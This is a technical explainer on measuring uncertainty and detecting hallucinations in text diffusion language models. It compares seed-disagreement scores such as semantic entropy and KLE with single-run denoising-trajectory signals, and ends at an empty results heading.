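# Uncertainty estimates from noise seeds and denoising steps in text diffusion models

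## How does a diffusion model write text, and where does chance enter?

A text diffusion model is a language model that starts from noise and refines it into a passage over many steps. Most language models in use are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. A diffusion model works on every position at once, so each step produces a rough draft of the whole passage. The idea comes from image generation, where a network learns to clean up corrupted pictures and can then make new pictures from noise alone.

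Diffusion models, like autoregressive models, produce fluent falsehoods. Uncertainty estimation tries to warn users by giving each answer a number that indicates how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers can repeat the run with different noise and compare the results, or measure how much the draft changes within one run. They can also vary the model's weights to estimate uncertainty about the parameters themselves. These methods depend on which random numbers a run uses and what the model predicts during the run, and the two main families of diffusion model differ in both. A *masked diffusion model* starts from a row of mask symbols and replaces them with tokens over several steps. An *embedding-space diffusion model* removes Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) from continuous vectors and then turns the vectors into tokens.

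### Filling in masks

Much of the work on uncertainty uses two open masked models, LLaDA and Dream. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens of text. For each training text, they drew a number t between 0 and 1 and masked each token with probability t. The network takes the masked text and outputs, for each masked position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, summed over the masked positions and divided by t. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a similar loss but started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, and trained on 580 billion tokens.

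If LLaDA is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and has room for a four-token answer, it starts with the question and four masks. The network's first pass returns a probability distribution for each of the four positions. With invented numbers, "The" might get 0.90 in the first position, "capital" 0.80 in the second and "is" 0.85 in the third, while in the fourth "Canberra" might get 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.30. The most likely tokens form "The capital is Canberra". This is the *clean prediction*, the model's guess, at an intermediate step, of the finished text. The sampler, the procedure that turns predictions into text, keeps only one of these tokens, say "The", and masks the other three again. The second pass takes "The" and the three masks as input, so its predictions take the new word into account. After four passes no mask remains.

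A token's *commitment* is the step at which a masked model fixes it. In LLaDA's basic procedure, a visible token stays unchanged for the rest of the run, so if "Sydney" fills the fourth position early on, later steps fill the remaining positions with "Sydney" already in place. When the run moves from noise level t to a lower level s, each masked position stays masked with probability s/t and otherwise receives a token. With four equal steps, those probabilities are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so a four-token answer gains one token per step on average. The *denoising trajectory* is the sequence of intermediate states and predictions, and the *endpoint* is the final answer of a complete run.

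A sampler can commit several tokens in one pass, which makes diffusion models fast. But the network predicts each position separately, so two tokens from the same pass may not fit together. *dOPSD* (2026), a paper on training such models on their own outputs, reports that quality drops sharply for both LLaDA and Dream when the sampler commits more than one token per step.

The sampler also needs a rule for which predictions to keep at each step and which to mask again. Nie and colleagues write that, in principle, this choice should be purely random. They also tried low-confidence remasking, which keeps the tokens with the highest probability and masks the rest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the instruction-tuned LLaDA scored 72.0% with random remasking and 12.9% with low-confidence remasking. It scored 73.8% with low-confidence remasking inside blocks of 32 tokens, which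 the model fills from left to right. The 12.9% score was so low because the fine-tuning data contained many end-of-text symbols as padding, and a sampler that prefers confident predictions puts far too many of these symbols into the answer.

Dream's default sampler does not use blocks. At each step it commits a token at the position whose distribution has the lowest entropy. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

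### Denoising vectors

Inside a neural network an embedding, a vector of numbers, stands for each token. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, ran the diffusion process on these vectors. "The capital is Canberra" becomes four vectors, and generation starts from four vectors of pure Gaussian noise. At each step the network takes the noisy vectors xₜ and outputs f(xₜ, t), its estimate of the clean ones. This is again a clean prediction, only now it consists of vectors. The next state mixes the estimate with new noise:

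xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱ · f(xₜ, t) + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is a fresh Gaussian draw, and ᾱ rises towards 1 during the run, so the share of noise shrinks. Early on, the fourth vector of the estimate may lie between the embeddings of "Canberra" and "Sydney", and later steps move it towards one of them.

The final operation, the *readout*, turns vectors into words. In Diffusion-LM, a softmax layer gives every word a probability for each vector, and the most probable word is chosen. Li and colleagues found that the final vectors often did not correspond to a single word. They changed the training so that the network predicts the clean vectors at every noise level, and they added a "clamping trick", which replaces the estimated vectors with the nearest word embeddings during the run. Later steps can still change the words selected by clamping.

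Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022) proposed CDCD, which stays closer to ordinary language models, in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*. Its network reads noisy embeddings but outputs a probability for every token, and they trained it with cross-entropy. The predicted clean embedding is then an average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, for example 0.6 times the vector for "Canberra", plus 0.3 times the vector for "Sydney", and so on. They saw it as an advantage that a continuous state can hold a blend of several candidates at each position until the very end, whereas a masked model can hold only a definite token or a mask.

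*Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026), an essay from August 2026, describes how research on text diffusion has moved between discrete and continuous methods. The first attempts, in 2021, corrupted tokens directly. Continuous methods flourished in 2022, beginning with Diffusion-LM, but after 2023 virtually all new work was discrete. One possible reason is a measurement from May 2023, which found that a continuous model called Plaid was 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one. Hybrids of discrete and continuous methods appeared in the second half of 2025, and continuous methods made a full return in 2026. Dieleman attributes their return mainly to distillation, the training of a second network to reproduce many denoising steps in a few, which comes more naturally to continuous models. He helped to write CDCD, calls his account fairly subjective, and acknowledges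 that he is guessing about the causes.

Two models from the revival recur below. *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adopts CDCD's main ingredients: embeddings learned together with the denoiser, cross-entropy training, and a clean prediction that averages embeddings. After the last denoising step, LangFlow runs the network once more and takes the most likely token at each position. *ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses vectors from T5, an existing text encoder. These vectors depend on context, so "Canberra" has a different vector in each sentence. The network learns to predict these vectors by minimizing squared error, and it switches only in the last step to a decoding mode that produces scores for tokens. To answer a question, ELF places the clean vectors of the question before the noisy vectors of the answer.

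These models are small. LangFlow has 130 million parameters and the largest ELF has 652 million, compared with 8 billion for LLaDA, a masked model. This difference in size helps explain why most measurements of uncertainty come from masked models.

### Where the random numbers go

A *noise seed* is the number that fixes the random draws of one generation run. *Seed disagreement* is how much the final outputs differ across runs of the same prompt with different noise seeds. Chance can enter through the starting state, the noise that the sampler adds at each step, the drawing of tokens, or the order in which tokens become final. The sampler, as much as the model, determines which of these sources are active.

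| Model and sampler | Starting state | Noise at each step | Choice of tokens | Order of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, random remasking | all masks | none | likeliest | random |
| LLaDA, low-confidence remasking | all masks | none | likeliest | follows from the probabilities |
| Dream, default | all masks | none | random draw | follows from the entropies |
| Diffusion-LM | Gaussian noise | fresh Gaussian noise | likeliest, at the readout | no commitment before the readout |
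| LangFlow, ODE | Gaussian noise | none | likeliest, at the readout | no commitment before the readout |
| ELF, stochastic variant | Gaussian noise | small amount | likeliest, at the readout | no commitment before the readout |

Masked models have no initial noise because every run starts from the same row of masks. Some discrete models, such as DiffusionGemma, do have initial noise because they are "uniform-state" models, which corrupt text with random tokens instead of a mask symbol.

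The low-confidence algorithm in the second row of the table, which Nie and colleagues give for LLaDA, contains no random draw. Ten noise seeds therefore produce ten identical answers, and their agreement carries no information about uncertainty. This setting is common. *dOPSD* evaluated LLaDA at temperature 0 with low-confidence remasking. A temperature below 1 sharpens the token distribution, and at 0 the sampler always takes the most likely token. *dOPSD* ran Dream at temperature 0.1 with top-p 0.9, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. These settings allow only a little randomness.

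Measuring seed disagreement on such a model requires raising the temperature, which can change more than the amount of variation. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces the order in which Dream committed tokens on one GSM8K problem with 256 positions. Under the default settings, Dream filled them roughly from left to right. At temperature 0 and without top-p, but with the same lowest-entropy rule, the order reversed. Dream committed the end-of-text symbols first, and only three tokens of a truncated answer remained. One problem can't show how often this happens, but it shows that decoding at two temperatures can follow two different orders. Comparing uncertainty scores between those temperatures would then mix the effect of the order with the effect of the added variation.

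Continuous models offer another choice, between a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and an ordinary one (ODE). An SDE sampler adds fresh noise as it goes, much as Diffusion-LM does. An ODE sampler only follows a direction of movement, and the network supplies exactly one direction for each combination of vectors and noise level. In ELF's version the clock t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (clean vectors), and each step of length Δt updates the vectors z like this:

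z ← z + Δt · (x̂ − z) / (1 − t)

Here x̂ is the network's clean prediction of where the vectors should end. At t = 0.5, a step of 0.1 moves the vectors a fifth of the way to x̂. The formula contains no random number, so two runs from the same initial noise take the same path and end in the same text, as long as the prompt and the solver's settings match. *A Sharp Convergence Theory for The Probability Flow ODEs of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes such a sampler as "fully deterministic except for the initialization".

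ELF has one more source of chance, because Hu and colleagues draw the intermediate values of t at random and then sort them. If a program draws a new set for every run, the same initial noise can lead to different paths, even with the ODE.

An ODE run still yields different text across seeds, because the initial noise varies. In theory, it yields the same variety as the SDE. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook treatment, explains why. The ODE's drift, its direction of movement, is chosen so that a large collection of runs has the same distribution at every noise level as it would under the SDE, although individual paths differ. Getting this match requires both removing the SDE's noise term and halving the term that pulls towards likely data.

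That equality holds only with a perfect network and infinitely small steps, which real models don't have. Chen and colleagues trained LangFlow on web text and sampled it with both the ODE and the SDE. They measured generative perplexity, which is low when a second language model, here GPT-2, assigns the text high probability. It was 36.5 with the ODE and 23.8 with the SDE, though some of the gap may come from the temperature of 0.9 that they used with the SDE. Either way, a figure for seed disagreement on a continuous model means little unless the reader knows which sampler was used.

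### Which probabilities a monitor can read

Many uncertainty scores for autoregressive models start from token probabilities, which masked diffusion models also provide. At every step, the network outputs a full distribution over tokens at each position, as *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) describes for LLaDA. A program with access to the model can record all of these distributions.

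Text diffusion models do not directly provide a probability for the whole answer. An autoregressive model gets the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, point out that masked models do not natively use this left-to-right chain, and that diffusion models in general have no exact likelihood that can be computed in practice. One can instead estimate a bound on the likelihood by masking random parts of a finished answer and checking how well the network restores them. Nie and colleagues needed 128 such maskings for a stable estimate on LLaDA, and more than 1,000 with a less careful way of choosing the masks. It takes less computation to use the commitment probability, which is the probability the network gave a token at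 the step where the sampler fixed it.

Some embedding-space models have token probabilities before the final step, even though they work on vectors. Whether a model has them depends on its loss function. CDCD and LangFlow are trained with cross-entropy and compute a distribution over the whole vocabulary at every step, because they need it to form the next clean prediction. In the running example, a monitor inside LangFlow could read probabilities of 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney" halfway through the run, just as it could in LLaDA. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still lists direct cross-entropy training among the standard ways to train such a denoiser. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) applies CDCD to speech synthesis, with the same token probabilities at each step.

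Squared-error models are less forthcoming. ELF outputs only vectors until the last step, where it computes token scores and takes the highest. Diffusion-LM is an intermediate case. Its softmax layer would accept the clean prediction from any step, but the layer learned its job on nearly clean vectors, and its probabilities for a half-finished estimate may mean little. With ELF the nearest-word shortcut is missing as well, since a context-dependent vector has no fixed table of words to compare it with. (One can run ELF's own decoding mode before the end, an experiment that belongs with the evidence on denoising steps.)

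Latent diffusion models denoise a representation that may cover several tokens or a whole paragraph, and Hu and colleagues list eight of them that need a separate decoder to recover the text. The decoder may well compute token probabilities, but these measure only how clearly the finished representation specifies particular words. A representation that clearly specifies "Sydney" would give that word a high probability, even if the denoising could have led to a different city. If a model's operator returns only text, as many commercial services do, an outside monitor has only the answers to work with, whichever of these designs the model uses.

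### Unsettled answers and wrong answers

Suppose several noise seeds give "The capital is Canberra", "It is Canberra" and "Canberra". Only the wording differs, but a score that compares texts word by word would wrongly count this as uncertainty about the answer. If half the runs give Canberra and half give Sydney, the answer itself differs. Semantic entropy is meant to measure only differences in the answer, so it groups answers with the same meaning before measuring their spread.

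Consistent answers can still be factually wrong, because accuracy depends on the world as well as on the model. If all the runs answer "Sydney", for example, the model is consistent but wrong. A *stable error* is a wrong answer that the model reaches early in a run and repeats across seeds. A model can also vary between two answers and still give the right one in the run that the user sees. Studies therefore have to test whether an uncertainty score finds errors, and most use one of two measures.

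AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. For example, if six answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and those at 0.9 and 0.6 are wrong, the two wrong and four right answers form eight pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 ranks above all four right ones, and the wrong answer at 0.6 ranks above three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.88. Adding a stable error, a seventh answer that is wrong but has a score of 0.05, lowers the AUROC to 7/12, or 0.58, because it adds four pairs and ranks below the right answer in each.

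PRR, the prediction rejection ratio, measures what a user gains by discarding the most uncertain outputs. For the original six answers, these are the shares of right answers among those that remain:

| Answers discarded | By the score | Ideal order | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Summed over the three rows, the score beats random discarding by 0.55, and the ideal order beats it by 0.80. The PRR is the ratio of the two, about 0.69. A PRR of 0 means the score is no better than random, and 1 means it is ideal. The PRR is negative if the score tends to discard good answers first. The full calculation uses the area under a curve, which this sum approximates. Vazhentsev and colleagues stop at 50% rejection, as the example does, because they consider it seldom practical to discard more than half of the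 outputs.

They prefer PRR partly because it also works for tasks such as translation, where answers are better or worse instead of right or wrong. But PRR requires a measure of answer quality. For arithmetic and multiple choice they counted correct answers, but for translations, summaries and open questions they used other neural models as graders, so grading errors affect the PRR on those tasks. PRR and AUROC scores from different studies can't be compared directly, because 0.5 is no better than chance for AUROC but respectable for PRR.

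## What does disagreement between seeds measure?

A seed disagreement score measures how much a model's outputs differ when it runs the same prompt K times with different noise seeds. The runs need some randomness, but masked models usually run at low temperatures, which provide little or none. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore generated the answers they wanted to check at temperature 0 and the comparison runs at temperature 1. Such a score describes the model at temperature 1, so it is useful for checking the temperature 0 answers only if questions whose answers vary widely at temperature 1 also tend to get wrong answers at temperature 0.

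When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, its output may depend on details that have nothing to do with the question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of its examples, a language model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave KRAS G12C, the right answer, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Disagreement between seeds can reveal this arbitrariness, but not errors that the model repeats with every seed. Seeds can also disagree without any error, since a request such as "Name a prime number" has many right answers.

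### From ten runs to one score

Suppose ten runs on "What is the capital of Australia?" give five different strings:

| Output | Runs |
|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra | 3 |
| It is Canberra | 2 |
| Canberra | 2 |
| The capital is Sydney | 2 |
| Sydney | 1 |

The simplest scores compare wording. *Lexical similarity* is the average ROUGE-L over all pairs of outputs, where ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It can be higher for two outputs that give different answers than for two that give the same answer. For example, "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" score 0.75 because they share three of their four words, while "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra" score only 0.40.

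Entropy over the exact strings has a related weakness. For the ten runs it is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.56 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. It would be just as high if all five strings named Canberra.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy for autoregressive models. It groups the outputs by meaning before computing the entropy. The first three strings form a group of seven runs and the last two form a group of three, so the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61 nats. The other 0.95 nats of the entropy over strings came from wording alone. If all five strings meant the same answer, they would form one group and the semantic entropy would be 0.

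Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if a language model classifies each as entailing the other in the context of the question. Semantic entropy has two versions. The original adds up the probabilities that the generating model gave to the outputs in each group, so it needs token probabilities. The discrete version uses each group's share of the runs, as in the example, and needs only the text. Across 30 combinations of autoregressive model and task, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.79 for the original version, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. The discrete version performed about as well as the original.

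*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no grouping with degrees of similarity. Its score, KLE, also needs only the text. An entailment model compares every pair of outputs in both directions, scoring each direction 1 for an entailment, 0.5 for a neutral relation and 0 for a contradiction. The two scores are added to give the weight of the link between those outputs in a graph, and these weights form a matrix W. The heat kernel, e^(−tL), turns the graph into a matrix of similarities, where L = D − W, D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of W, and t controls how far similarity spreads through the graph. This matrix is scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, and KLE is the entropy of its eigenvalues λ, −Σ λ ln λ.

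For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical meanings (s = 1) give a KLE of 0, unrelated ones (s = 0) give 0.69, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.33. Discrete semantic entropy could only be 0 or 0.69 for the same pair. The two scores are equal when similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, so the Canberra example would again score 0.61. Using the autoregressive model Llama 2 70B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, Nikitin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 for KLE and 0.77 for both versions of semantic entropy.

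### Errors in grouping by meaning

A grouping can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and some runs gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The entailment check put these answers in separate groups because the year does not imply the day, and the resulting entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

A more lenient check would fix that case, but it could hide a factual difference in another. Suppose four runs output "1 October 1998", three output "1998" and three output "1 November 1998", and the check treats a year and a full date within that year as equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer only with the first member of each group. If the first answer is "1998", both dates join its group and the semantic entropy is 0, although the answers disagree about the month. If the first answer is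 "1 October 1998", the three November answers form their own group and the entropy is 0.61. The same ten answers can get either score, depending on their order. Comparing only with the first member is reliable only if two answers that match a third also match each other, which isn't always true under a lenient check.

KLE does not depend on order because it compares all pairs. But it still relies on an entailment model, and if that model treats October and November as equivalent, KLE will not reflect the difference either.

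Long texts are harder to compare because two passages may agree on some facts and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated three new answers per question and measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Comparing whole passages would have mixed uncertainty about the facts with variation in which facts the model mentioned.

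### What a few runs miss

If a model gives a second answer with probability 0.1, five independent runs all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Ten runs all miss it about 35% of the time. This holds for any kind of model. Missed answers contribute nothing to an entropy estimate, so the estimate is too low on average. With ten runs, it cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers and a true entropy of ln 100 = 4.61 nats.

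McCabe, Melamed and colleagues measured the shortfall on five autoregressive models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), using an estimate from 100 runs in place of the unknown true value. With ten runs, the mean squared error of discrete semantic entropy depended heavily on the task. It was between 0.09 and 0.68 on HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting passages, and between 1.64 and 2.04 on biomedical questions.

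One way to correct for answers missed by a small number of runs comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing rule estimates the probability that the next run gives a new answer as the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If ten runs split nine to one, the estimate is 1/10. The Chao–Shen estimator uses this to shrink the observed shares from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.81 and 0.09, then divides each term of the entropy by the probability that ten runs would include that answer. Together, these steps raise the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53. A variant by McCabe and colleagues, which also uses graded similarities to estimate the number of possible meanings, cut the error on the biomedical questions to between 0.69 and 0.83.

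A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily detect more errors. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) introduces another correction for unseen answers. In simulations with more possible answers than runs, it had the lowest average error of the estimators compared, but a variant of it came third in overall AUROC at detecting wrong answers from language models. Chao–Shen also leaves the score at 0 when all ten runs agree, because its correction depends on answers that appear exactly once, and there are none.

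Another option is to vary the number of runs by prompt. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes adding runs only until the variance of the entropy estimate is low enough.

### Results on four diffusion models

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these scores on eight datasets of questions, summaries and translations. Their three masked models are LLaDA-1.5 (a later version of LLaDA), Dream and the 8-billion-parameter ReFusion. DiffusionGemma is a uniform-state model. The table gives the mean PRR over the eight datasets.

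| Model | Type | KLE | Semantic entropy | Sequence probability | CoCoA-MTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | masked | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Dream | masked | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| ReFusion | masked | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| DiffusionGemma | uniform-state | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities in the answer and needs no repeated runs. Semantic entropy here means the original version, which uses token probabilities. CoCoA-MTE multiplies the average entropy of the token distributions by the average dissimilarity between the answer and the other runs' answers.

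On all three masked models, KLE did far better than semantic entropy. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the probabilities and the way diffusion models generate text. They took the probabilities from the final denoising step, when most of the text is already in place. These probabilities may reflect how well each token fits the finished draft, which can be high even for a wrong answer if it is fluent. The training loss of masked models also covers only masked positions, so their outputs at filled positions may mean little. Semantic entropy weights the groups by these probabilities, so in the Canberra example, one "Sydney" run with an inflated probability could outweigh several "Canberra" runs.

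The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, mostly support this explanation. The models produce only one token per answer on this test, so sequence probability involves no product. Its PRR of 0.34 on MMLU was its best result on LLaDA-1.5. On Dream, its PRR on MMLU was 0.71, well above KLE's 0.52. ReFusion is an exception, with a PRR of −0.09.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also replaced the final-step probabilities with the likelihood estimate from random masking. This raised the mean PRR of semantic entropy from 0.19 to 0.27 on LLaDA-1.5 and from 0.12 to 0.28 on ReFusion, but lowered it from 0.26 to 0.15 on Dream. Output length may partly explain the drop on Dream. When they used the same likelihood estimate in CoCoA, dividing it by output length raised the mean PRR on Dream from 0.43 to 0.53.

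I would be wrong to credit the whole gap to the probabilities, though.

Unlike this version of semantic entropy, KLE ignores probabilities and uses graded similarity. Results for discrete semantic entropy would separate the effects of these two differences, but Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report any. EigenScore offers a partial check. It measures how widely the runs spread in the model's internal vectors, without using token probabilities. Its mean PRR on LLaDA-1.5 was 0.34, close to KLE's.

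Probabilities can also help on masked models. CoCoA-MTE, which uses them, slightly outperformed KLE on Dream and ReFusion. Its advantage came largely from translation, where it scored 0.72 and 0.76 on the two datasets with Dream, compared with 0.47 and 0.55 for KLE. KLE did better on TriviaQA with both models. On DiffusionGemma, KLE and semantic entropy tied at 0.30. A uniform-state model has to evaluate every visible token, because any of them could be noise, and this may make its final probabilities more informative than those of a masked model.

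The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On LLaDA-1.5, KLE had a PRR of 0.60 on TriviaQA but only 0.17 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. A GSM8K output is a worked solution of up to 256 tokens. Two solutions can reach the same answer by different steps, or different answers by similar steps, so an entailment model that compares whole solutions may fail to detect whether the answers match. EigenScore reached 0.45 on the same problems, which suggests that the runs contained information that KLE did not capture. The gap was larger on DiffusionGemma, where EigenScore reached 0.72 and KLE 0.18. But KLE reached 0.60 on GSM8K with Dream and 0.49 with ReFusion, so it does not always perform poorly on long solutions.

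### Locating the doubtful tokens

A score for the whole answer doesn't show which part of it is doubtful. *OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) looked for disagreement at each token position in two masked models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The researchers ran each prompt eight times in parallel, committing tokens in a different random order in each run. They reasoned that an early wrong token makes the rest of the text more likely to agree with it, while another order may commit a different token first and lead to a different answer.

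OSCAR computes the entropy of the eight final tokens at each position. If five runs have "Canberra" in the fourth position and three have "Sydney", the entropy there is 0.66, and it is 0 wherever all eight agree. The program flags the 20% of positions with the highest entropy and joins neighboring ones into spans. It then takes the output closest to the consensus, masks the flagged spans again and has the model refill them, optionally with a retrieved Wikipedia passage as evidence.

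On RAGTruth, a dataset with human-annotated hallucinations, the flagged 20% of positions contained 67.3% of the hallucinated ones for LLaDA-8B, compared with the 20% expected from random flagging. This figure needs some caution because RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in text from other language models, and Shah and colleagues do not explain how they applied those marks to LLaDA's outputs. At 9% to 20% of hallucinated positions, depending on the dataset, all eight runs agreed on the wrong token, so this method gives no signal there.

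The corrections provide separate evidence that the flagged positions matter. On three question sets, refilling the flagged spans raised LLaDA-8B's average F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) from 62.9 to 69.0, while refilling random spans lowered it by 0.1. On 500 TriviaQA questions, OSCAR fixed 57 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong.

The entropy alone detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.827 on LLaDA-8B. The paper's higher figure of 0.865 is for the full procedure, after correction and with GPT-4o judging correctness. With exact matching against the reference answers, the full procedure scored 0.764. In the same comparison, lexical similarity averaged 0.601 and semantic entropy 0.559, but these baseline scores are unreliable. Semantic entropy scored 0.689 on TriviaQA in the main comparison and 0.547 when Shah and colleagues reran it under a uniform protocol.

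Comparing tokens by position also brings back the problem of counting different wordings as disagreement. "The capital is Canberra" and "It is Canberra" give the same answer but have different tokens in every position. OSCAR doesn't group outputs by meaning, so shifting the text by one word can look like doubt about everything that follows.

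## What can be read from a single denoising run?

Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one, and a masked model's runs differ little at temperature 0, so the temperature has to be raised. Scores based on a single run avoid both problems. The model predicts the clean text at every denoising step, so a program with access to the model can record these drafts and their probabilities while the model produces its answer. If the model has not learned the information needed to answer, the drafts may keep changing, or the sampler may have to commit low-probability tokens.

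### Changes in the drafts

Suppose a masked model answers "He was born in Paris" when asked where Antoine de Saint-Exupéry was born. It commits one token at each of five steps and fills in the city last. The drafts differ only in the city, for which the most likely token at each step is Paris, Lyon, Lyon, Paris, Paris. The final answer is wrong, since Saint-Exupéry was born in Lyon.

Vazhentsev and colleagues defined several scores for such a record. The simplest is the number of steps, which varies only if the sampler can stop early or commit several tokens at once when the network is confident. With one token per step, every five-token answer takes five steps. The remasking count, the average number of predicted tokens that the sampler masks again at each step, has the same limitation. In this five-step case, the sampler masks 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 tokens again, an average of 2, for every question.

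A flip is a change in the likeliest token at one position between two consecutive steps. If the city in an answer changes from Paris to Lyon and back, that counts as 2 flips. The score for a whole answer is the total number of flips divided by the number of tokens. The score doesn't account for meaning, so a change from "born" to "raised" counts as much as a change of city.

Average dissimilarity compares each draft with the final text, using a function D that is 0 if the two have the same meaning and 1 if they differ. Two of the five drafts name Lyon, so the score is 2/5 = 0.40. In practice, D comes from a RoBERTa network that rates the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. An early-weighted version multiplies the five comparisons by 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The Lyon drafts fall on the second and third steps, so the weighted score is (0.8 + 0.6)/5 = 0.28.

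*Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applied semantic entropy to the drafts of one run instead of the endpoints of many runs. *Temporal semantic entropy* groups the drafts by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. With equal weights for all steps, Paris has a share of 0.6 and Lyon 0.4, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67 nats. The order of the drafts doesn't affect the score, so a run with three Paris drafts followed by two Lyon drafts would also score 0.67, although it has only one flip and ends in a different city.

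The remaining scores need token probabilities. Entropy along the run averages the entropy of the token distributions over all positions and steps. The commitment score averages each token's negative log probability at the moment the sampler fixed it. If "Paris" had a probability of 0.55 at that moment and the other four tokens had 0.95 each, the score is (0.60 + 4 × 0.05)/5 = 0.16. This corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.85, so averaging in the other four tokens hides much of the doubt about the city.

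In *TRE*, Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026) compute temporal-weighted revealing entropy (TRE). They take the entropy at each position when its token is committed, multiply it by a weight that rises from near 0 to 1 during the run, and sum the results instead of averaging them. Suppose the sampler commits five tokens, with the city last, and the weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the entropy is 0.69 for the city and 0.2 for each of the other tokens, the four easy tokens contribute 0.40 and the city 0.69, for a total of 1.09. If the sampler had committed the city first, TRE would be only 0.70.

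In the table, the steps s run from 1 to T, and the answer y has n tokens. At step s, ŷₛ is the draft, rₛ is the number of tokens masked again, and Hₛ(i) is the entropy at position i. The probability of token i when the model commits it is pᵢ, and the share of drafts in meaning group k is Pₖ.

| Signal | Formula | Needs token probabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps used | T | no | 5 |
| Remasking count | (1/T) Σₛ rₛ | no | 2 |
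| Flips | (1/n) × total flips | no | 2 flips in total |
| Dissimilarity | (1/T) Σₛ D(ŷₛ, y) | no | 0.40 |
| Early-weighted dissimilarity | (1/T) Σₛ ((T − s + 1)/T) · D(ŷₛ, y) | no | 0.28 |
| Temporal semantic entropy | −Σₖ Pₖ ln Pₖ | no, with equal weights | 0.67 |
| Entropy along the run | (1/T) Σₛ (1/n) Σᵢ Hₛ(i) | yes | depends on all 25 distributions |
| Commitment probability | −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ | yes | 0.16 |
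| TRE | Σₛ (s/T) × sum of Hₛ(i) over tokens committed at s | yes | 1.09 |

The scores marked "no" still require the intermediate drafts or the sampler's log, which a service that returns only finished text does not provide.

A token's probabilities can change between steps even when its most likely word doesn't flip. *Stability-Weighted Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures this change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token's distributions at consecutive steps. If Lyon rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and Paris falls from 0.4 to 0.1, no flip occurs, but the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.23. On average, a large divergence means the newly filled words carried information about this position, so the words still missing may carry more. The paper uses the divergence to choose which tokens the sampler should commit, not to grade finished answers.

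None of these scores is computed using the correct answer. If the question had been about Jean-Paul Sartre, who was born in Paris, the same drafts and probabilities would have given the same scores for a correct answer. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the scores detect errors.

### Results on four diffusion models

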